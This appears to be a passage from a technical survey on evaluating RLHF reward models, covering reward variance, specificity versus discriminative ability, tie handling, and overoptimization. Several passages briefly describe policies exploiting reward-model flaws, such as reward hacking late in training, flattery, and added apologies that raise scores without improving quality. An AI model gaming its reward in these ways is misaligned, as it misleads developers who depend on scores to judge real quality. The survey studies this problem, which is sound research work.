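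*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a similar problem with a public benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of which reward model would produce the better policy than accuracy on UltraFeedback prompts from the policy's own training set. RewardBench 2 accuracy even correlated negatively with the gain in true quality. A defender of accuracy can accept this finding as a reason to measure accuracy on the right prompts and answers.

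### High variance without accuracy

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six policies. The table shows the gain in true quality, with the best result for each policy in bold:

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
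| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy, as the third theorem would suggest. Some differences are too small to count, such as those in the last row and the gap between the top two models for Pythia-1B. Others are clear. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best teacher was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, even though it scores only 74.5 on the first RewardBench and two of the models it beat score 88.4 and 90.9.

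RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies. As the theory predicts, this made its own score rise quickly, and by the most in every case, but much of that gain was not an improvement in quality. Its on-policy accuracy was only 64% to 68%, against 70% to 76% for the other three reward models. It never produced the best policy, and it produced the worst in four of the six cases.

### Later support

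The speed limit leaves open whether high variance does any good. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, supply a guarantee in that direction. They study REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and prove that with a small enough step size $\eta$, the expected gain from one update on a prompt is at least

$$\frac{\eta\,c_{\min}}{4}\,\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

The proof assumes that the objective is smooth and that the squared length of the gradient is at least $c_{\min}$ times the variance. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which already links high variance to a steep gradient. The proof also guarantees a gain only in the score used for training, and RM-Gemma-2B's record shows that this can differ from a gain in quality.

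Leng and colleagues use the theorem to choose prompts for training models to reason about images and text. A pass/fail checker grades the answers. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the variance of the grades is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct and falls to 0.09 when 90% are. Their method favours prompts near the peak and prompts that elicit varied reasoning, and they report better results on mathematical and logical reasoning. If the checker is reliable, all of this variance comes from real differences between right and wrong answers, whereas some of the variance in a learned reward model's scores may come from scoring errors.

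In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) change the scores instead of the prompts. For each group of answers, they choose new scores that maximize the variance while keeping the same average, staying within a fixed range and never reversing the order of two answers. The top answers then get the maximum score, the bottom answers get the minimum, and any answers in between share a single value. For example, if four equally likely answers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the allowed range is 0 to 10, the new scores are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the variance rises from 3.5 to 17. The researchers report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. They also suggest that the result helps explain why simple rule-based rewards worked well for DeepSeek-R1, since widely spread scores look much like pass/fail ones.

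Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, found a common practice that lowers variance. Many developers grade answers against a list of criteria and then average the results into one number. Lan and colleagues sort the criteria into classes such as accuracy and completeness. If every class score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is below $\rho$, then the variance of the weighted average satisfies

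$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \;<\; \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_{m}\beta_m^2\Big) \;<\; \sigma^2$$

where $\beta_m$ is the weight of class $m$ and the weights add up to 1. With five equally weighted classes and $\rho = 0.5$, the average has at most 60% of the variance of a single class.

To check this, Lan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 answers to each of 5,000 health questions from the HealthBench dataset, and a larger model graded them. The combined score had an average variance of 0.10, while the five classes had variances between 0.16 and 0.20. Training on one class at a time gave better results than training on the combined score for all four model sizes tested. The largest model's HealthBench score, for example, rose from 0.762 to 0.788.

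Variance may not have caused this improvement. Training on one class at a time also changes what the policy learns at each stage, and the order of the classes affected the results. Some of the variance lost in averaging may have been useless, because averaging also cancels a grader's random mistakes. The model that provided the rewards also graded the final answers.

### What GRPO does to the argument

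All three of these later papers train with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so cancels out differences in scale. Razin and colleagues flattened ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001, which would leave GRPO's advantages practically unchanged. The clearest demonstration that low variance slows training therefore depends on a method without this division.

Variance still matters under GRPO when the scores are pass/fail. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. With continuous scores, exact ties are rare, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes most of the direct effect of a narrow spread. If this division follows the adjustment proposed by Yang and colleagues, it also cancels the variance their method adds, and any benefit must come from the new spacing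 of the scores.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with public reward models using GRPO on three of the policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models for each policy, but it gave the best average result for two of the three policies, although the differences for one of those two were within the margin of error. Three policies are too few for a firm conclusion, but these runs don't support choosing the reward model with the highest variance when training with GRPO.

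### Short training and unexplained variance

Razin and colleagues present their theory as describing short training runs. Their main experiments lasted six epochs, or three passes over the prompts, and they note that developers commonly stop after a few. In longer runs with a learned reward model, true quality levelled off sooner than in runs trained on ArmoRM's own scores, and could start to fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the original policy. A developer planning a long run therefore has more reason to care about accuracy.

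They also do not settle how to build a reward model with higher variance. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise from estimating gradients from a few samples, and it did not change their results in preliminary tests. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between chosen and rejected answers.

Larger gaps between scores help only if they reflect differences in quality, but the variance formula counts every gap. If the policy answers the earlier rainbow question with "red" and "green" equally often, a reward model that scores "red" 5 and "green" 1 has a variance of 4 on this prompt, although neither answer is better. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore argue that the source of the variance matters, not the amount, because variance helps training when the answers differ in quality and harms it when they are equally good.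 Adding accuracy to the measure doesn't solve the problem if the accuracy test leaves out ties between equally good answers.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues can't settle whether score gaps between equally good answers harm training. ArmoRM gives continuous scores, so by its standard practically no two answers were equally good. The section "Do score differences between equally good answers harm training?" covers experiments that do include such answers.

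## The case for measuring discrimination and specificity separately

In a simple case, we can calculate how much of the reward variance comes from differences in quality. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt are good and half are bad, with average scores of 1 and 0. If the scores within each half vary around their average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of all the scores together is

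$$\operatorname{Var} = \tfrac{1}{4} + \sigma^2$$

The first term comes from the gap between good and bad answers, which the policy should learn from. The second comes from gaps between equally good answers. It makes up 31% of the variance when $\sigma$ is 1/3 and 74% when $\sigma$ is 5/6, and we can't determine the split from the total alone. If every answer in a GRPO group is good, all the variance comes from the second term, yet the advantages are as large as in a group with real differences in quality.

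In a paper posted in June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive when it gives clearly different scores to equally good answers. They suggest that oversensitivity may explain why some reward models imitate human preferences almost perfectly but still train bad policies. They propose replacing pairwise accuracy with two separate measures, one for pairs with a better answer and one for pairs whose answers are equally good.

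### The two definitions

Take two answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest score gap that still counts as a tie. The discriminative ability of a reward model is

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') > \varepsilon \;\big|\; q(x,y) > q(x,y')\big)$$

In words, this is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than the tolerance. The specificity is

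$$\operatorname{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; q(x,y) = q(x,y')\big)$$

or the probability that two equally good answers get scores within the tolerance of each other. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

Discriminative ability and specificity each range from 0 to 1, and no pair of answers counts towards both. A larger tolerance can only lower discriminative ability and raise specificity, so neither grade means much without the tolerance used.

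The word "specificity" has a different meaning in medicine. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a medical test's specificity is the share of people without the condition, as determined by a reference standard, who test negative. The closest equivalent for a reward model would be the share of bad answers that it rejects, which concerns single answers rather than pairs.

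High specificity in the medical sense does not imply high specificity in the sense used here, or vice versa. A checker that passes every answer rejects no bad ones, so its medical specificity is 0, but it gives any two equally good answers the same score, so its specificity in the sense used here is 1. A reward model might instead score every bad answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and every good answer above 2. Rejecting everything below 2 would catch all the bad answers, for a medical specificity of 1, but two bad answers would almost never get the same score.

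### What pairwise accuracy combines

The definition of pairwise accuracy that Razin and colleagues use gives credit for a pair when the score gap and the quality gap have the same sign. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in a test whose answers are equally good. The signs can match in two ways:

1. Both gaps are zero. This requires the answers to be equally good, which has probability $p$, and the scores to be equal given that they are, which has probability $\operatorname{Spec}(0)$. The product is $p\operatorname{Spec}(0)$.
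2. Both gaps are positive or both are negative. Either way, the answers differ in quality and the better one scores higher, which has probability $(1-p)\,D(0)$.

No pair can fall under both headings, so the probabilities add up:

$$\text{acc} = (1-p)\,D(0) + p\,\operatorname{Spec}(0)$$

Pairwise accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the two grades at zero tolerance, with weights that depend on the makeup of the test. If every pair has a chosen and a rejected answer, $p$ is zero and accuracy equals discriminative ability. Such a test doesn't measure specificity, however many pairs it contains. Using harder pairs, the remedy that defenders of accuracy favour, doesn't change this.

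Adding pairs of equally good responses to the test doesn't solve the problem either if we still report a single number. Continuous scores almost never tie, so $\operatorname{Spec}(0)$ is practically zero and accuracy can't exceed $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of these pairs in the test. If they make up half the test, even a reward model that ranks all the other pairs correctly gets only 50%.

Current practice treats equal scores as a defect. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge videos, notes that published benchmarks usually leave out the pairs that a model scores equally. VisionReward, which gives equal scores to 21% of pairs, ranks second when the benchmark leaves them out and seventh when it counts them as errors. *IRPM* (2026) gives half a point for equal scores, the average a coin toss would earn. Its reward model gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs, and averaging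 eight sampled scores for each answer cut that to 0.47%.

Averaging makes sense when one answer in every pair is better than the other. But it would also break ties between equally good answers, and a test without such ties wouldn't reveal this problem.

### A precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem several years earlier. They score translations with automatic metrics, much as reward models score answers, and check the metrics against human experts' judgements. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that experts had given equal scores to 53% of the translation pairs in one English-German dataset. In most of these pairs, neither translation contained an error. Such ties should become more common as translation systems improve.

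Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. They make up 15 pairs, nine unequal and six equal. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Metric's scores | Unequal pairs ranked correctly | Equal pairs tied | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
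| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The first metric makes one mistake and the second makes six. But three measures that the field's annual competition used over the years gave the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78, because they excluded pairs that people scored equally.

Deutsch and colleagues proposed an accuracy measure that gives credit for correct ties. They also suggested reporting separately the share of equal pairs that a metric scores as ties and the share of unequal pairs that it ranks correctly. These are specificity and discriminative ability under other names. Viswanathan and colleagues add the claim that both matter for reinforcement learning, and a theory of how much improving one must reduce the other.

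The translation data also show why a combined accuracy isn't enough. On the English-German data, the best metric reached an accuracy of 60.5%, while a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score reached 53.4%. The dummy can't tell a better translation from a worse one, and it scored that high only because ties were so common.

### The Wimbledon example

We can compute both grades by hand for the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Its eight answers form 28 pairs. The answers fall into two quality classes, correct and incorrect, one with two members and the other with six. This gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of unequal quality and 1 + 15 = 16 pairs of equal quality.

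ArmoRM's scores for these answers lie close together, so the tolerance has to be small, and 0.008 will do. Novak Djokovic, a correct answer, scores 0.053 higher than Martina Hingis, an incorrect one, so ArmoRM separates this pair. It does so for 7 of the 12 unequal pairs:

$$D(0.008) = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 58.3\%$$

In the other five pairs, the correct answer either scores lower or leads by no more than 0.008. Among the 16 equal pairs, only three have scores within 0.008 of each other:

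$$\operatorname{Spec}(0.008) = \tfrac{3}{16} = 18.75\%$$

ArmoRM thus gives clearly different scores to the two answers in 13 of the 16 pairs in which neither is better.

A single accuracy figure with the same tolerance would be 10 out of 28, or 36%. A reward model that gave all eight answers the same score would get 16 out of 28, or 57%, even though a policy could learn nothing from it. Separate grades show this failure, because the constant model's discriminative ability is 0.

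A single prompt can serve as an illustration, but it isn't enough to assess ArmoRM. Each answer appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one odd score can change both grades substantially.

### A perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate reward model would have no such trouble. Viswanathan and colleagues show otherwise with a simplified model of how scores arise. There are two quality classes, bad ($q=0$) and good ($q=1$), and each answer's score is

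$$r(x,y) = s\,q(x,y) + d + \eta(y)$$

where $s$ is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, $d$ is an offset that depends on the prompt, and $\eta$ is noise that varies from answer to answer. The offset cancels out whenever one subtracts one score from another, so we can set it to zero. Dividing all scores by $s$ puts the class averages at 0 and 1. From here on, the tolerance is in the same unit, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means a tenth of the distance between the classes.

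Suppose first that the noise is bounded, with every value between −0.5 and 0.5 equally likely. Bad answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer outscores every bad one, so pairwise accuracy on unequal pairs is 100%.

We can find the two grades by treating the noise values of two answers as the coordinates of a point in a square with sides of length 1. Every point is equally likely, so the probability of an outcome is the area of the region where it occurs.

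For a good answer and a bad one, the score gap is $1 + \eta - \eta'$. It falls within the tolerance only if the good answer's noise is near its minimum and the bad answer's is near its maximum. These points form a triangle in one corner of the square, with two sides of length $\varepsilon$ and an area of $\varepsilon^2/2$. Therefore

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

For two equally good answers, the gap is $\eta - \eta'$. The answers tie if the point lies in a band along the square's diagonal. Outside the band are two corner triangles with sides of length $1-\varepsilon$ and a combined area of $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so

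$$\operatorname{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 = 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$$

At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 0.995 and specificity is 0.19. This reward model never ranks a pair wrongly, but it gives clearly different scores to 81% of equally good pairs.

A larger tolerance helps, but only up to a point. The average of the two grades is

$$\frac{D(\varepsilon) + \operatorname{Spec}(\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

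The slope of this curve is $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 2/3$. At that tolerance, discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. This is the highest average that any tolerance gives, even though the ranking is flawless.

### Why a threshold does better than a tolerance

Suppose we now replace each score above 0.5, the midpoint between the two class averages, with 1 and every other score with 0. Every good answer then gets 1 and every bad answer gets 0, so discriminative ability and specificity both equal 1 for any tolerance below 1.

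The threshold succeeds because it depends on where each score lies, whereas a tolerance depends only on the gap between two scores. Suppose two good answers score 0.6 and 1.4, and in another pair a bad answer scores 0.45 and a good one 0.55. Any tolerance wide enough to tie the first pair, with its gap of 0.8, also ties the second, with its gap of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 ties the first pair because both scores are above it, and separates the second because the scores are on opposite sides of it.

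Psychologists know a similar result from experiments in which people judge whether two stimuli are the same or different. According to *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, the best performance comes from categorizing each stimulus separately and then comparing the categories.

The threshold has to be in the right place, though. If it falls inside the range of one class, it splits equally good answers into passes and fails. For a class with average score $c$ and a threshold at $\tau$, Viswanathan and colleagues calculate the oversensitivity as

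$$\max\!\big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - 2(\tau - c)^2\big)$$

The share of pairs from the same class that get different results is zero when the threshold is at the midpoint and rises to one half when it is at the class average. If the threshold is at 0.75 instead of 0.5, a quarter of the good answers fail, so discriminative ability drops to 0.75, and 37.5% of pairs of good answers get different results. If pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers are equally common, specificity is 0.81, and the average of discriminative ability and specificity is 0.78. The raw scores average 0.59 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 0.83 at the best tolerance.

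### Noise without limits

Real noise has no sharp limits, and real reward models make ranking errors. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with normally distributed noise. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$, the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one value, which gives the grades for the raw scores:

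$$D_{\text{raw}}(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Spec}_{\text{raw}}(\varepsilon) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

With a threshold at the midpoint, each answer lands on the correct side with probability $\Phi(\rho/2)$. The threshold separates a good answer from a bad one if both land on the correct side, and it splits two equally good answers if exactly one of them does. So, for any tolerance below 1,

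$$D_{\text{thr}} = \Phi(\rho/2)^2, \qquad \operatorname{Spec}_{\text{thr}} = 1 - 2\,\Phi(\rho/2)\,\big(1-\Phi(\rho/2)\big)$$

The table gives the values at a tolerance of 0.1 for three signal-to-noise ratios. The second column shows how often the raw scores rank an unequal pair correctly:

| $\rho$ | Correctly ranked | $D$, raw | Spec, raw | $D$, threshold | Spec, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
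| 1.2 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For $\rho = 3$, the threshold lowers discriminative ability by about 0.10 and raises specificity by about 0.71. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold improves specificity at every signal-to-noise ratio as long as the tolerance is at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. They also prove that it improves the average of the two grades at every signal-to-noise ratio and every tolerance below 1.

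The second result guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. At $\rho \approx 1.2$ and a tolerance close to 1, the average rises by only about 0.012. Few people would choose a tolerance that wide, since it covers nearly the whole distance between good and bad. At a tolerance of 0.1, the same reward model gains 0.14. The gain also shrinks towards zero as $\rho$ grows, because nearly noiseless scores need no correction.

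The top row is the most concerning because the reward models developers have for difficult prompts are closer to ranking 80% of unequal pairs correctly than 98%. In that row, the threshold raises specificity by about 0.53 but lowers discriminative ability by 0.25, from 0.78 to 0.53. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of missing a real difference and reporting a spurious one. The plain average treats these mistakes as equally harmful, and nothing in the theory justifies that choice. A developer who considers a missed difference more than about twice as harmful as a spurious one should keep the raw scores.

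### Ties and reversals

The loss looks less serious once we separate two ways a reward model can fail to discriminate. It can score the worse answer higher (a reversal) or score both answers the same (a tie). Both count as failures of discriminative ability, but a reversal pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a tie doesn't push it toward one answer over the other.

An older measure, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, treats positive and negative cases separately. It plots the share of positive cases that pass a test against the share of negative cases that pass, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is a standard summary of how well the test distinguishes the two groups. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained that this area equals the probability of correctly ranking a random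 positive case above a random negative one, whatever the distributions of the scores. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area was 0.893, counting each pair of a normal and an abnormal scan with the same rating as half correct.

For continuous scores and two quality classes, the area under the ROC curve is therefore the same thing as raw discriminative ability at zero tolerance. The "correctly ranked" column in the table gives its value. Once a threshold produces many ties, the two measures diverge. At $\rho = 1.2$, the unequal pairs divide as follows:

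| | Correct | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, zero tolerance | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Midpoint threshold | 53% | 40% | 8% |

The threshold turns many correct rankings into ties, but it also removes more than half of the reversals. Of the pairs it separates, it ranks 88% correctly, compared with 80% for the raw scores. Thresholding lowers the ROC measure, which gives half credit for ties, only from 0.80 to 0.73. This supports Viswanathan and colleagues' position more strongly than discriminative ability alone does. It also shows that two reward models with the same discriminative ability may differ in how often they mislead a policy.

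### Choosing the tolerance

At zero tolerance, specificity is practically useless for comparing continuous reward models, because they all score about 0. A constant reward model scores 1, but neither score reflects how well a model judges. Separate grades for discrimination and specificity therefore need a sensible tolerance above zero.

The tolerance has no natural value because reward models use such different scales. The tolerance of 0.008 that suits ArmoRM would produce hardly any ties under Skywork V1, whose scores for Djokovic and Hingis differ by 20.6. Viswanathan and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt before applying a common tolerance.

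Deutsch and colleagues use a procedure called tie calibration to choose the tolerance from the data. It tries every observed score gap as the tolerance and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy, counting correct ties. Evaluating each metric at its best tolerance allows a fair comparison between metrics with continuous scores and those that use a few whole numbers. But the best tolerance for one dataset may not suit another. For the metric BLEURT-20, it carried over fairly well between two years of English-German data, with accuracy changing by about 2%. It carried over badly for Chinese-English, perhaps because people had scored 23% of the pairs equally in one year and 41% in the other.

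A tolerance also can't define quality classes. If A is as good as B and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C, but ties within a tolerance can break this rule. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 1, the first answer ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first doesn't tie with the third. Sorting answers into groups, as a threshold does, avoids this inconsistency.

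### Finding the threshold

The theorems show that a good threshold exists but not how to find it. The offset $d$ changes from prompt to prompt, so each prompt needs its own threshold. A developer could put it between the average scores of good and bad answers to that prompt, but calculating those averages requires knowing which answers are good, and a developer who knew that would have little need for a reward model.

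A threshold guessed from the scores can separate answers that are equally good. For example, if all eight answers in a group are equally good, a threshold at the median score still passes four and fails four, which splits 16 of the 28 pairs. Viswanathan and colleagues propose reward clustering, which groups answers whose scores are statistically close. The section "What separate measurement shows about four public reward models" covers how well this works.

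The theorems also rest on assumptions that Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge:

- **Two classes.** Many prompts have bad, passable and excellent answers. If three such classes are equally common, a single threshold leaves two of them together, so it can separate at most two-thirds of the unequal pairs. More classes need more thresholds. Viswanathan and colleagues expect their results to extend to this case but have not proved it.
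- **A linear score.** The average score has to rise in proportion to quality. With two classes this costs nothing, since any two averages fit on a line, but with three or more it is a real restriction.
- **Equal noise.** If the scores of good answers vary more than those of bad ones, the midpoint is no longer the best place for the threshold.

Some of the deviations are also systematic rather than noise, such as a preference for flattery, and a policy can learn to exploit them. As its answers become more flattering, the scores of both good and bad answers drift upwards, and more and more bad answers would pass a threshold fixed at the start of training. Recomputing the threshold for each new group of answers helps if all the scores drift together, but not if only some of the bad answers become more flattering.

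And if quality varies continuously, so that no two answers are ever exactly equal, there are no pairs on which to measure specificity. The section "Can two answers be equally good, and how would one test for it?" discusses whether quality classes exist.

### The size of the gaps

Both grades count pairs, so they don't measure how far a gap exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a gap of 0.11 between two equally good answers lowers specificity as much as a gap of 5 does. These two gaps affect policy-gradient training very differently, because larger advantages produce larger changes.

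*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) makes this objection to the tie-aware accuracy that Deutsch helped devise. It proposes taking every pair of translations of the same text, computing the gap between the metric's scores and the gap between the human scores, and correlating the two sets of gaps. A metric then does well if its large gaps occur where people see large differences, and a small gap between two equally good translations lowers the correlation only slightly.

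To compare correlated gaps with tie-aware accuracy, DiIanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of translation error, which found every error of that type and no others. They then checked whether each measure gave higher scores to the detectors of more serious errors. The rank correlation between a detector's score and the severity of the error it found was 0.74 for correlated gaps and 0.30 for tie-aware accuracy, which depended more on how common the error was.

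They also graded a metric that takes only the translation as input, not the original text, so it can measure fluency but cannot check the meaning. It came 6th of 26 metrics under tie-aware accuracy and 16th under correlated gaps. But one extreme score can distort the result under correlated gaps.

Reward-model developers could use this method only where they have numerical ratings of quality, because a preference label records which answer is better but not by how much. Measuring discriminative ability and specificity only requires someone to sort the answers into classes. But developers who use these measures should also look at the sizes of the gaps between rewards, because two reward models with identical grades can still differ greatly in how strongly they push a policy towards one of two equally good answers.

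## The case for judging a reward model by the policy it produces

Discriminative ability and specificity are averages over pairs, so they can hide a rare but serious error. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless, but the reward model scores it above all the others and is otherwise perfect. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model looks almost flawless on a test of random pairs. But best-of-16 returns a worthless answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Training can make this worse, because each update makes the overrated answers more likely.

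Some researchers conclude that testing a reward model on a fixed set of pairs cannot replace optimizing a policy against it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) say the ultimate test of a reward model is the quality of the language model it produces.

### Overoptimization

As a policy trains against a reward model, the policy's reward score usually keeps rising, while its true quality often rises at first, peaks and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against each proxy and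 tracked the gold score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold score fitted two simple formulas, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe the early gains, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ describe how quickly overoptimization reduces them. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores.

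The fall in quality also tells us something about the reward models' errors. If a score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Under these assumptions, part of any gain in score would be luck, but a higher score would still mean higher expected quality, so quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that either the noise doesn't fit the assumptions or something else causes the fall in quality. One possibility is a systematic error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a policy can easily learn to add.

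Optimizing against a flawed reward model does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

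$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The other two policies are optimized with identical settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold model.

The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

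With independent normal noise, this shouldn't happen. Accuracy $a$ would then determine the fraction $s$ of any gain in score that is real, which is the ratio of variances in the formula above:

$$s = \cos^2\!\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, half the gain would be real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths. Wen and colleagues computed this relation numerically and found reward models that departed from it. True quality hardly fell as $N$ grew when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, quality fell noticeably with almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

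Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization. This finding and the later study's could both be right, since Gao and colleagues used a single gold model, while the clearest contrast in the later study is between two gold models. But a developer can't choose the gold standard and doesn't know which finding applies.

Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the accuracy test. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the test's correlation with policy results from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. But more answers require more labelling, and with the number of human comparisons held constant, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, up to a point, but gave no significant advantage for PPO. Taking the test answers from the policy didn't consistently help, which is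 surprising given the case for on-policy accuracy.

The quality of the test answers mattered more. The most informative pairs contained a top-ranked and a middling answer for PPO, and a middling and a poor answer for best-of-N. The researchers attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, which makes it depend more on how the reward model ranks very good answers.

### Errors among the top-scored answers

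Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason why errors at the top matter most. They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution but may be in the wrong order. For the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective, average quality is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

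where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. The exponential puts most of the weight on high scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

Consider two reward models that each get half of the answers in reverse order. One reverses the worst half and the other the best half. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly, because they err only when both answers come from the reversed half. But the formula gives very different policies, starting from an average quality of 0.50:

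| Penalty $\beta$ | Perfect ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A reward model that makes errors among bad answers and one that makes as many errors among good answers would get the same score on a test of evenly sampled pairs. But as the KL penalty weakens, the first model's errors stop mattering, while the second model's errors produce overoptimization.

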